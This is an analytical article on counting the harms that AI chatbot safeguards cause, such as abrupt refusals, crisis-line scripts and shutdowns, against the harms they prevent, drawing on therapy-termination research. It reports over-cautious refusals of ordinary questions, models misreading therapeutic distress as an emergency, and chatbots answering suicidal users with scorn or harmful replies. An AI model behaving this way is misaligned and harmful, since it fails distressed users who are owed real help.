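# Counting the harms a safety intervention causes as well as the ones it prevents

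## What it means to count a safeguard's harms

A safeguard is any measure that a developer or regulator adds to a product to protect its users. On an AI chatbot, it can be a refusal to discuss a topic, a referral to a crisis line, a time limit, an age ban or the removal of a feature. Like a medicine, a safeguard can harm some of the people it is meant to protect. Counting its harms means measuring them and comparing them with the harms it prevents.

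*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) describes a case from an anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote. A user in distress had been confiding in a chatbot and felt "100% unconditional empathy" from it. Then an automated safety warning flagged severe distress and a risk of self-harm, and the conversation broke off. At such moments, chatbots typically switch to a scripted reply, either declining to continue or giving the number of a crisis line such as 988 in the United States. The user came away distressed and isolated.

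The user's distress is evidence about whether the rule helped, but it doesn't settle the question. To settle it, one would have to know how much danger the user was in before the warning, whether the user then called a crisis line or anyone else, and how the following hours and weeks went. One would also have to know how the same night would have gone if the chatbot had kept talking, which is the hardest part to find out. Because the rule fires on many people, one would need the same information about the others, including anyone who called the number, got help and never posted about it.

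Hard stops of this kind may be less common than they were. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Crisis Now that a chatbot usually sends a suicidal user elsewhere. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on September 2026 tests of 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation, but after the user declined, 14 of the 17 offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies. The researchers tested the models directly, without the extra safety layers that consumer apps may add, so app users may encounter more abrupt endings.

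### Harm, cause and comparison

Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by a treatment or protective measure itself. The word joins the Greek for "physician" and "origin". *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* (Morris, McCloskey and Bulman, 2022) traces its first use in medical literature to a 1924 psychiatry textbook by Bleuler, who used it for patients' bad psychological reactions to a doctor's diagnosis. That early use, for harm caused by words, is closer to the chatbot case than the drug reactions physicians used the term for after the Second World War. Software can also contribute to iatrogenic harm. *Patient Safety and the Question of Dignitary Harms* gives the example of an IT bug that leads to surgery on the wrong part of the body.

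The term "adverse event" is looser and covers any bad outcome recorded during an intervention, whether or not the intervention caused it. The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common rules for clinical trials, adopted its current guideline in January 2025 (GaBI Online, *ICH adopts Good Clinical Practice Guideline for clinical trials*, 2025). Under that guideline, an adverse event "does not necessarily have a causal relationship with the treatment" (Global Health Training Centre, *ICH GCP R3 glossary*). But usage varies. *The Moment of Patient Safety* (Sirrs, 2024) quotes a British government report from 2000 that reserved almost the same term for events that did injure the patient, and estimated that these occurred in one in ten hospital admissions.

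The looser sense suits data collection because people can record an event before debating its cause. If a user self-harms on the night after a chatbot gives a hotline number, that is an adverse event. Whether the safeguard contributed is a separate question, and self-harm and suicide generally have several causes.

Psychotherapy shows how far apart the two notions can lie. Curran, Parry and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Therapy Harm?*, cite three figures:

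- Between 5% and 8.2% of patients end therapy in worse mental health than they began it.
- In a British survey of 14,587 patients, 5% reported lasting bad effects from therapy.
- Among 564 people in a light form of cognitive behavioural therapy, about half reported some adverse experience.

Only the survey of lasting effects tries to isolate harm caused by therapy, and it relies on the patients' own view of the cause. Some people who got worse would have done so anyway, and therapy that works can involve distress along the way.

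The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the safeguard, or with a different version of it. It is central to the standard textbook by Hernán and Robins (2020), *Causal Inference*. Each person has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the treatment's effect on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, so researchers estimate an average effect by comparing the share of a group that would suffer the bad outcome if everyone had the treatment with the share that would suffer it if no one did. Course notes on the book from UC Davis use an imaginary family of 20, in which ten would have the bad outcome if all took the treatment and ten if none did. The average effect is zero, which is compatible with a treatment that did nothing and with one that rescued five people and injured five others.

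Net harm is the harms a safeguard causes minus the harms it prevents, for the same people over the same period, so a positive figure means the safeguard does more harm than good. The choice of period can change the result. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals, who rated examples of chatbot refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for effects in the first minutes and hours and 4.07 for effects in the days, weeks or months after. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, not measured outcomes, but a company that stopped measuring after an hour might well get a worse result than one that waited a month.

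The choice of counterfactual matters at least as much. A blunt hotline script might do good compared with no protection but harm compared with a better-designed alternative. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 out of a possible ten refusals, but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies during that time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral almost at once and asked about safety every time.

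A chatbot without safeguards is not necessarily a kind listener. In one case from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a companion chatbot playing a therapist recognised that a test persona, a middle-aged man, was having suicidal thoughts and answered him with scorn.

Confounding is a difference between the compared groups, other than the intervention, that could explain their different outcomes. Studies of crisis safeguards are prone to it because the safeguards act most on the people who are worst off. After a change of subject, the chatbots in the Nepal tests returned to the referral in 68.4% of the conversations that had opened with an intent to act, and in 40.0% of those that had opened with a passive wish to be dead. If a company found more self-harm among users who got repeated referrals than among users who got only one, the reason may have been that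 the first group was already at higher risk.

### The ways in which support ends

A refusal takes away one conversation. Other measures take away a feature, a familiar model or the whole service. They differ in how much warning people get, whether the loss can be reversed, and how many people lose something.

| Form of withdrawal | Notice | Way back | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in mid-conversation | Usually none | The user can rephrase, start again or try another chatbot | One at a time, though the same rule runs in every conversation |
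| Removed feature | As much as the company chooses to give | The company can restore it | Everyone who used the feature |
| Retired model | The company can announce a date | The company can bring the model back if it has kept a copy | Everyone who relied on that model |
| Age ban | The company or regulator can announce a date | The user has to grow older or prove their age | A whole age group, plus adults whom the age check misjudges |
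| Full shutdown | From months to none | Seldom any | Every user at once |

Refusals add up, even though a single one looks minor beside a shutdown. According to Ni and Yang, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users wrote something that pointed to suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so a crisis rule could act on about a million people a week.

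Notice matters because it allows a taper, which is a gradual, announced reduction instead of an abrupt stop. A company can wind down a feature or service over weeks, but it can't taper a refusal whose reason arose ten seconds ago. It can still explain early on that such limits exist, and both the users and the professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed asked for this explanation.

The company's motive also affects the count. A firm that retires a model to save money, or that goes bankrupt, may hurt its users as badly as one that acts to protect them. But the shutdown was not a safeguard, so there may be no prevented harm to subtract. Such cases are still useful for learning how much losing a chatbot hurts users.

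### Three costs, and what an accurate trigger can fix

False-positive harm is the harm a safeguard does to people when it acts on them by mistake. One man in the Tang interviews told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He stopped feeling that the chatbot was on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it.

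*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four language models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients deliberately revisit the traumatic memory and are expected to feel distress. The models tended to treat that distress as an emergency, calming the patient and inserting crisis resources into a controlled exercise. They scored about 0.91 or above for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe cases three of the four scored between 0.22 and 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. A panel of language models did the scoring and no patients took part, so the study shows a safeguard misfiring but not anyone getting hurt.

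Better detection would deal with both of these cases, but not with delivery harm, where a safeguard is right to act but harms the person by the way it acts. Another man in the interviews thought of ChatGPT as a friend, and he became angry and very sad when it would no longer talk to him, though looking back he thought it had been right to tell him to seek help. One of the clinicians said that a bare crisis number can make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them".

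Even a safeguard that picks the right people and treats them gently can take away something that was helping them. One woman in the study manages a disability and saves her energy for the people she is able to see. She said that losing ChatGPT would not give her a full social calendar and would leave her "more alone and more sad". That is her own forecast, and nobody has checked it against what happens to people like her who do stop using it. But the same reasoning applies to any withdrawal. An age ban that identified every 15-year-old correctly, and that the company explained kindly and months ahead, would still take away whatever good the chatbot had been doing them. The ban might still be right if the chatbot was doing them more harm than good, but the lost benefit should be counted among the ban's harms.

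### Two worries that pull in opposite directions

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that some developers design their chatbots' crisis responses to limit their own liability, mainly by refusing to engage beyond a standard referral. Their example is a teenager who speaks about distress for the first time, gets a template reply, and is less likely to try again. A teenager like that files no complaint, and in the company's records, the safeguard would appear to have worked. The example is hypothetical, and the paper presents an argument without measurements. Kaveladze and colleagues want to keep protections in place but have chatbots behave more like the teachers, religious leaders and peers whom some programmes train to spot a crisis, stay with the person and connect them to care.

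They also suggest that governments shield developers from liability if their products follow agreed design guidelines. Several of them disclose that they work or have worked at Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot. This raises the opposite worry, that companies may use talk of iatrogenic harm as an excuse to weaken protection. A company that earns more when people keep talking has its own reasons to find interruptions harmful, and saying "our safeguards were hurting people" sounds better in public than giving those reasons.

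Many clinicians also lean towards caution. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside called for strict guardrails, with a response that depends on whether the person plans to act that day or has thoughts that come and go. The professionals in the Tang study generally supported referral to human care. Some preferred it even though they knew it can feel like abandonment, because they could not predict how a user would take anything else the chatbot said.

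Both worries can be true of the same company, and the evidence so far on what companies are doing fits either. Nepal and colleagues tested an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence in recommending it fell by about half. Some readers will see this as less nagging, and others as the retreat they had predicted. The second reading has some support, because the chatbots that stopped soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. The researchers write that their data cannot show why the newer versions changed. The data also cannot show which version leaves people better off, because the user was a script.

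## The arithmetic of net harm

Finding out which version of a safeguard leaves people better off requires adding up each version's effects on everyone it acts on, including people it flags by mistake. A simple form of this sum needs eight quantities. Nobody has yet measured several of them for a chatbot, but writing out the sum shows which ones matter most.

### Building the sum

Among N users, a share p is at risk of some serious harm, such as a self-harm injury that needs hospital care. The safeguard catches a share s of those at risk, so it correctly flags N × p × s people.

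Without the safeguard, each rightly flagged person would have a risk r of coming to serious harm over some follow-up period. The safeguard removes a fraction e of that risk, for example because some people call the crisis line. It also adds a risk c, which covers delivery harm, such as the distress of being cut off, and the loss of whatever good the conversation was doing. The person's risk therefore falls by r·e − c.

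The remaining users, a share 1 − p, are not at risk, but the safeguard flags a fraction f of them anyway. It has no risk to remove for these people, and it adds a small one, d. Putting the two groups together gives:

**Serious harms prevented, net = N × [p·s·(r·e − c) − (1 − p)·f·d]**

A positive result means the safeguard prevents more harm than it causes. Net harm is the same number with the sign reversed. The sum excludes people at risk whom the safeguard misses, because it changes nothing for them.

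The best-known figure for p is the 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations point to suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warned that this estimate could change materially as the company's methods improved. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still relied on it. With 900 million weekly users, it would mean 1.35 million people a week.

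The figure is an imperfect measure of the share at risk. It leaves out people who hide their suicidal thoughts and includes some who write about them but are in no immediate danger. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people may be counted again the next week.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users. In the table below, p is OpenAI's estimate and every other value is invented. The last column gives the value at which the net result would fall to zero if the other values stayed the same.

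| Term | Meaning | Value in the example | Net result is zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Users | 1,000,000 | – |
| p | Share at risk | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| s | Share of those at risk whom the safeguard catches | 90% | 67% |
| r | Their risk of serious harm without it | 2% | 1.91% |
| e | Fraction of that risk it removes | 30% | 28.7% |
| c | Risk it adds for people rightly flagged | 0.5% | 0.53% |
| f | False-alarm rate | 1% | 1.35% |
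| d | Risk it adds for people wrongly flagged | 0.01% | 0.0135% |

Of the million users, 1,500 are at risk. The safeguard catches 1,350 of them and wrongly flags 9,985 other people. Among the 1,350, it prevents 8.1 serious harms (1,350 × 2% × 30%) and causes 6.75 (1,350 × 0.5%). Among the 9,985, it causes about 1.0. On net, it prevents about 0.35 serious harms.

Without the safeguard, the 1,500 people at risk would have suffered 30 serious harms. With it, the total is about 29.65, because the safeguard prevents eight serious harms but causes nearly eight others. A company could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second.

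With these invented values, the harms prevented and caused nearly balance, so small changes can reverse the result. If c rose from 0.5% to just over 0.53%, the safeguard would do more harm than good. If the company halved c by ending conversations more gently, the net number of harms prevented would rise to about 3.7, more than ten times as many. A perfect detector, which caught everyone at risk and never gave a false alarm, would raise the net number to only 1.5 if it treated people no more gently than before.

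These numbers aren't evidence that real safeguards are close to the break-even point. But whenever c is larger than r·e, the safeguard does net harm to the average person it correctly flags, and a detector that catches more of these people increases the total harm.

### What is known about the terms

The safeguard in the example flags 11,335 people, of whom only about one in eight is at risk, even though it wrongly flags just 1% of everyone else. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 15% of users were at risk, as might be true of a service for psychiatric patients, 94% of the flags from the detector in the example would be correct. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), which describes a crisis detector from the health technology company Verily,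 therefore projects the share of correct flags for a range of crisis rates. The part of Verily's detector that sorts messages by type of crisis made 82 false-positive and 43 false-negative errors in a test on 898 messages.

Estimates of s vary widely. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, with a false-negative rate of 0.50% for the system as a whole, which on the usual definition puts s at 99.5%. The true share is probably lower, because an audit of transcripts can only find risk that someone put into words. In the scripted tests of *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, companion apps recognised a crisis between 44.2% and 58.3% of the time, and xAI's chatbot Grok did so 85.0% of the time. Yet Grok's replies were repeatedly harmful in 82.5% of its tests. Identifying people at risk does them no good unless the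 response lowers their risk, so s and e are separate terms in the sum.

Even for a single product, s can depend on when someone measures it. OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026 that is meant to alert parents to dangerous conversations. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If so, s was close to zero for a teenager who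 wrote about suicide on the first day and higher for one who had done so for a month.

A company can raise s by making its detector more sensitive, but this usually raises f as well. OpenAI reports in *Helping people when they need it most* that some content got past its filters because the detector underestimated how serious it was, and that it is adjusting the thresholds. Whether this adjustment helps people depends on r, e, c and d, for which there is much less evidence.

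Companies instead publish mostly data on the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as desired in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. That figure measures what the model wrote, not what happened to anyone afterwards, and the clinicians who helped to judge such replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Ni and Yang call much of what c covers "abrupt refusal secondary harm", but they offer a framework and a research agenda and do not estimate its size.

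Evidence on e is hard to get because what follows a referral usually happens outside the chat. NPR reports that ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to a 29-year-old woman who later died by suicide, and that it is unclear whether she contacted it. To estimate e, researchers would need to know whether thousands of people contacted the services they were referred to, and how those people fared compared with similar people who got no referral.

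### What a comparison can observe

Suppose a company could turn the safeguard off for a random half of the at-risk people it flags. With the values in the example, 2.0% of those without the safeguard would come to serious harm, against 1.9% of those with it. The company would learn that r·e − c is 0.1 percentage points, but not whether the safeguard had removed 0.6 points of risk and added 0.5, or had removed 0.1 and added nothing. In the first case, the company has a powerful safeguard that it delivers badly and could improve a great deal. In the second, it has a harmless one that barely works.

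To isolate delivery harm, the company would have to compare an abrupt version of the safeguard with a gradual one. Both would flag the same people and recommend the same crisis line, but the gradual version would acknowledge what the person had said, explain the rule and offer some choices before handing over, much as Ni and Yang propose. If the gradual version halved c, 1.65% of the people who got it would come to serious harm, against 1.9% of those who got the abrupt one, so abruptness would add 0.25 percentage points of harm.

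That reading assumes that both versions prevent the same amount of harm. If the gradual version also persuaded more people to call the crisis line, part of the gap would be extra prevention, and the company would need to record calls as well as harms to tell how much. The comparison would also miss harm that both versions cause, such as the loss of a conversation that was helping. Evidence from randomised trials, policy changes or patient records can isolate only the effects of what differs between the groups.

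Without a comparison, a company can't estimate any of the safeguard's effects. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that after ChatGPT reminded teenagers to take a break, nearly half paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. According to 凤凰网, the company presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but some of those teenagers would have stopped then even without the reminder.

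Chance variation is also a problem for a small service. With about 30 serious harms expected among a million users, the count would typically vary by five or six from one period to the next even if nothing changed, so a net effect of 0.35 would be too small to detect.

### Putting unlike harms on one scale

The sum so far weights all serious harms equally and omits milder ones. But a safeguard may prevent a few injuries and leave thousands of people feeling rejected for an evening. This kind of comparison is common in medicine, where a drug that prevents heart attacks may also cause nausea.

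Doctors often use the number needed to treat, which is how many people must have a treatment for one of them to avoid a bad outcome. It is one divided by the reduction in risk. The number needed to harm is the equivalent for a harm that the treatment causes. In the example, the safeguard prevents one serious harm for every 167 at-risk people it flags (1 ÷ 0.6%) and causes one for every 200 (1 ÷ 0.5%). For people wrongly flagged, the number needed to harm is 10,000. The two numbers are easy to compare when the outcomes are equally bad. But if the safeguard prevented one suicide attempt for every 167 people and gave one in 20 a miserable night, a reader would still have to decide how many miserable nights are as bad as one attempt.

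The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, includes that decision in the unit. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poorer health counts as less, and death counts as 0. Researchers commonly get the weights by asking people how much of their lifespan they would give up for better health. Suppose a false alarm lowers a person's quality of life by 0.1 for two days. The loss is only about 0.00055 QALYs per person, but about 5.5 across 9,985 people. If a serious harm takes away five QALYs on average, preventing a net 0.35 of them saves fewer than two QALYs. On these invented weights, the safeguard now does more harm than good, although a full account would also count any short-term comfort it gave.

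Decision curve analysis needs less information. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced it as a way to judge medical tests and prediction models by the consequences of acting on them. It starts from a threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient or doctor would choose to act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means that the doctor regards missing a cancer as nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. The odds then serve as an exchange rate between the two:

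**Net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ)**

Here n is the number of patients and pₜ is the threshold probability. In the hypothetical study that Vickers and colleagues use, 10% of the men have an aggressive cancer, and a test catches 40% of those men and clears 90% of the others. Among 100 men, it finds four cancers and leads to nine unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found, so the net benefit is 3 per 100, the same as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving all 100 men a biopsy would find ten cancers, but 90 of the biopsies would be unnecessary, so the net benefit would be zero.

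A patient who is more worried about cancer might have a threshold of 5%. At that threshold, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of about 5.3 per 100, compared with 3.5 for the test. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so people with different preferences can see which option suits them.

The sum for safeguards has the same form as long as r·e is larger than c. Dividing it by N × (r·e − c) gives a net benefit with an exchange rate of d ÷ (r·e − c). In the example this rate is one tenth, so ten false alarms cancel the benefit of one correct flag, and at least one flag in 11 has to be correct. About one in eight is, so the safeguard narrowly meets that threshold. If the company halved c, only one flag in 36 would have to be correct. A company that makes its crisis response gentler can therefore use a more sensitive detector and catch people it now misses.

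### Objections to a single total

One objection is that the weights look like measurements but are value judgements. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* (2019), on radiotherapy for breast cancer, concedes that the gain from a right decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Defensible weights can vary widely. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), on screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%. At 5%, a missed case counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and at 50% the two count the same. QALYs have a similar problem. Disability advocates object that they give less value to a year of a disabled person's life. A company that published only a total could choose whichever weights favoured its product.

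But a company that refuses to choose weights still chooses them implicitly when it sets its detector's sensitivity, because that setting determines how many false alarms it will accept for each person it catches. Accuracy figures can't replace the weights. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) points out that a test's sensitivity and specificity, which correspond to s and 1 − f, cannot show whether using the test does more good than harm.

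It is better to publish figures for each kind of harm separately before adding them up, so that readers can apply their own weights. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) calls for public audit trails that include false-positive and false-negative rates and the time it takes to hand a user over to a person. Those figures would help estimate s and f. A company would still need to follow up with people to learn anything about c and d.

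The other main objection is that an average can hide the people who are made worse off, as in the imaginary family of 20, so *What's the Harm?* (2022) argues that a change with an average effect of zero can't be called harmless. In the example, 27 of the 1,350 people rightly flagged would have come to serious harm without the safeguard, and about 26 do with it. The safeguard may have rescued one person and hurt nobody, or it may have rescued all 27 and hurt 26 others who would have been fine. A trial that counted only the totals would look the same either way. The paper's method uses what researchers know about people beforehand to narrow the range of possible answers, but it still gives only upper and lower limits.

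Differences in risk are one reason some people lose. Vickers and colleagues describe a heart drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and carries a 1% risk of an equally serious side effect. Only people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10% should expect to benefit from it. By the same reasoning, the break-even risk for a safeguard is c ÷ e, or about 1.7% in the example. The average person at risk, at 2%, gains slightly. Someone at 1% loses, because the safeguard removes 0.3 points of risk and adds 0.5, and someone at 4% gains 0.7 points. A hard stop might therefore be right for a person who plans to act tonight and wrong for someone with passing thoughts of death.

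People may also differ in how much being cut off harms them. Suppose c is 0.1% for half of the 1,350 and 0.9% for the other half, perhaps because the second half have nobody else to talk to. The average is still 0.5% and the total is unchanged, but the safeguard prevents a net 3.4 harms in the first half and causes a net 2.0 in the second. Reporting results by group would reveal this if the company could tell the groups apart and each was large enough to measure. The company might then keep the abrupt version for the first half and look for a gentler one for the second.

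Reporting ranges guards against false precision. If the company knew only that c lay between 0.1% and 1%, the result in the example could range from 5.8 serious harms prevented to 6.4 caused. The company couldn't claim that its safeguard worked, but it would have a good reason to measure c before spending more on its detector.

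## Therapy that ends without a plan

Nobody has measured how much it harms people in distress when a chatbot ends the conversation. Psychotherapy is the obvious place to look for a rough guide, because therapists also have to end conversations that patients may want to continue. The profession has detailed rules for ending therapy but much less evidence about how patients fare when it ends badly.

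### Who decides that therapy is over

Researchers sort endings mainly by who makes the decision. In a mutual ending, the therapist and patient agree to stop. In a patient-initiated ending, the patient leaves, often with little or no warning. In a forced termination, the therapist or service has to stop whether or not the patient is ready, as when a trainee's placement runs out. In a transfer, which can also be forced, the therapist leaves but hands the patient over to a colleague.

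When a safety rule ends a conversation with a chatbot, the user is in roughly the same position as a patient whose therapist has to stop treating them. Giving the user a crisis line number is a limited attempt to transfer them to other care. But much of the research on therapy that ends early is about patients who chose to leave, and they may have little in common with patients whose therapist ended the treatment.

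In *Termination of psychotherapy*, Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran (2025) found 67 published studies on how individual therapy with adults ends. They set out to exclude studies of patients who drop out, a topic with its own large literature, and also excluded studies of particular groups, such as people with borderline personality disorder. They did not grade the quality of the studies, and the methods varied too much to pool the results.

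It is unclear how often therapy ends for an outside reason. In one review, the share of patients who said theirs had ranged from 11% to 87% across studies, though the review elsewhere gives the lower figure as 7%. Small studies tended to report the higher figures. Therapists and patients also disagree about why therapy stopped. In one study, 44% of patients said they had reached their goals, but therapists said so of only 25.8%. Forced endings are common among trainees, though. In a study of social work students, 93% had been through one.

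### What goes with a good ending

Therapists tend to discuss good endings early. Those who practise cognitive behavioural therapy usually mention the end at the start, then taper sessions from every two weeks to monthly, quarterly and finally twice a year. In the studies that Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed, patients who took part in the decision to end were more likely to see their therapy as successful, and successful endings typically included a thorough review of the work. One study found that planned endings took up about 8% of the therapy, while other kinds got little or no preparation.

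Forced and premature endings were associated with regret and a feeling of still needing treatment. Patients felt more hurt and anger when the therapist had decided to end therapy, but sorrow and self-doubt were common regardless of who had decided. Patients who moved to a new therapist could become more anxious if the two therapists had never met.

Some therapists stop replying to their patients. Patients "ghosted" in this way felt frustrated, anxious and resentful. They often wondered whether they had caused it, though they held the therapist responsible. The feelings faded with time, so any count of this harm would depend on how long the follow-up lasted. Ghosting is probably the closest match in the review to a chatbot that breaks off a conversation, and Rabinowitz and colleagues cite only one study of it.

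A therapist's sudden death is a closer match for a service that shuts down without warning. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that there is no empirical research on therapy that ends this way.

Most of these findings are correlations. A good ending may well help patients, but it may also result from therapy having already helped them. Patients who have improved have good reason to agree that it is time to stop, to enjoy looking back over the work, and to rate the ending highly, while those who feel no better have less to review and may already be angry.

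### Outcomes after an early end

Measured symptoms seem to improve much less when therapy ends early. Altmann, Thielemann and colleagues (2018), in *Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs*, followed 584 patients of 120 therapists in Bavaria. They reported changes in symptoms as an effect size, d, which is the average change divided by a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For the 389 patients whose therapy ended regularly, d ranged from 0.98 for anxiety to 1.22 for depression. For the 195 who stopped early, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.43.

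Altmann and colleagues warn against reading the gap as the damage done by an early ending, because the effect sizes of the groups are not comparable. Patients who left over a problem with the therapy, such as a poor match with the therapist, had 13.4 sessions on average, less than half the 28.3 of those who finished. They were also more depressed at the start, fewer of them had a supportive partner, and 16.8% were unemployed, compared with 5.4% of those who finished. Any of these differences could slow a recovery, whether or not the therapy stopped early.

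The researchers tried to correct for this confounding by estimating how the groups would have compared if both had started with the same symptoms and attended 13.4 sessions, and the gap remained. But someone who reaches a regular ending after 13 sessions probably recovered quickly, and adjusting for the number of sessions can't remove that advantage.

A more basic problem is that these figures can't show how the ending of therapy affected patients. Patients who left early also stopped filling in questionnaires, so the researchers used each person's last available score, which in some cases dated from around the fifth session. Those scores measure progress before patients left, and any distress the ending caused would have come later.

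Insurance records did continue for a year after the therapy. Among patients who left over a problem, days off sick fell from 21.7 in the year before therapy to 12.4 in the year after, and days in hospital fell from 7.0 to 4.6. This is weak evidence that an early ending doesn't usually leave people worse off than before treatment. People tend to start therapy in a bad year, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, and the study had no untreated group for estimating how much.

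Forced endings are hard to identify in the German data. The researchers grouped patients whose insurer had refused to pay for more sessions with people who had moved house or gone into hospital, and patients whose therapist had broken off the treatment with people who had disliked their therapist. The first group is interesting because patients don't choose whether an insurer pays, but it had only 58 members, who were younger and better educated than the rest.

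More recently, Mc Glanaghy, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 47 National Health Service clinicians in Scotland for *Treatment as usual psychological therapy for complex post‐traumatic stress disorder* (2026). Complex post-traumatic stress disorder combines the usual symptoms of trauma with lasting difficulties in managing emotions, in self-image and in relationships. The survey, carried out in early 2024, asked each clinician about the last three patients they had discharged. The clinicians judged how each of 139 patients was doing when therapy ended.

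| How therapy ended | Cases | Improved | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 79 | 68 (86%) | 1 (1%) | 9 (11%) |
| Ended before it was complete | 39 | 24 (62%) | 11 (28%) | 4 (10%) |
| Patient dropped out | 10 | 2 (20%) | 6 (60%) | 2 (20%) |
| Other reasons | 11 | 10 (91%) | 0 | 1 (9%) |

One completed case has no recorded outcome. As in Germany, patients who finished therapy were more likely to have improved, but the share who got worse was about the same whether or not they finished. If stopping halfway often harmed people, we might expect that share to be higher among those who stopped, although a comparison of nine cases with four is weak evidence.

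The last row includes eight therapies that ended because the therapist moved, so these were forced endings in the strict sense. At least seven of the eight patients were rated as improved, but the clinicians made these ratings from memory, and a therapist who is leaving has some motive to believe that the patients will be fine. The ratings also cover nothing after the last session, so a patient who felt well then but felt abandoned a month later would count as improved.

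Some patients describe being harmed by how therapy ended. Curran and colleagues used 32 qualitative studies and 27 first-person testimonies to build a model of how therapy harms people, and one theme was patients feeling "suddenly left high and dry". Others had struggled to leave therapy when they wanted to. But when the researchers checked the model against a separate set of interviews and questionnaires, trouble with endings was one of three themes that did not reappear. They had also chosen accounts that described harm in detail, so the model can't be used to estimate how often endings cause harm.

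The therapy literature therefore gives good reason to think that some endings hurt patients, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how many do or how badly. Trials that randomly assign people to stop or continue a treatment avoid the worst of the confounding, so they are a better source for that estimate.

### When a therapist may stop

Professional codes have separate rules for why and how a therapist may end treatment. The Trust's *Risk Management* advice for clinicians quotes Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which covers both. Under the standard, psychologists end therapy when it is reasonably clear that the patient no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. They may also end it if the patient, or someone close to the patient, threatens or endangers them. Before stopping, they offer "pre-termination counseling" and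 suggest other providers as appropriate, unless the patient's or payer's actions prevent this.

According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment*, a psychologist under threat may end therapy abruptly. A psychologist who turns out to lack the skills a patient needs also has a valid reason to stop, but still has to prepare the patient and make any necessary referrals.

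The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) has similar rules and adds unpaid fees to the acceptable reasons for ending treatment. It forbids counsellors to abandon clients and requires them to help arrange further treatment when necessary, both during holidays and illness and after counselling ends. Counsellors must also explain to clients what will happen to their care if the counsellor dies, an event that researchers haven't studied.

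The American Counseling Association's 2014 *ACA Code of Ethics* defines abandonment in its glossary as an inappropriate or arbitrary ending that "puts the client at risk". A draft revision, which the association planned to finalise and publish in autumn 2026, keeps this definition. By this definition, a client can be very upset by an ending without having been abandoned. A counsellor who is moving abroad ends the relationship properly by giving two months' notice, talking the ending through and finding a colleague to take over. It would not be a proper ending to stop answering a suicidal client's messages. Dike (2023), who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee, wrote that patients' safety remains an ethical mandate during an ending, whatever the grounds for it.

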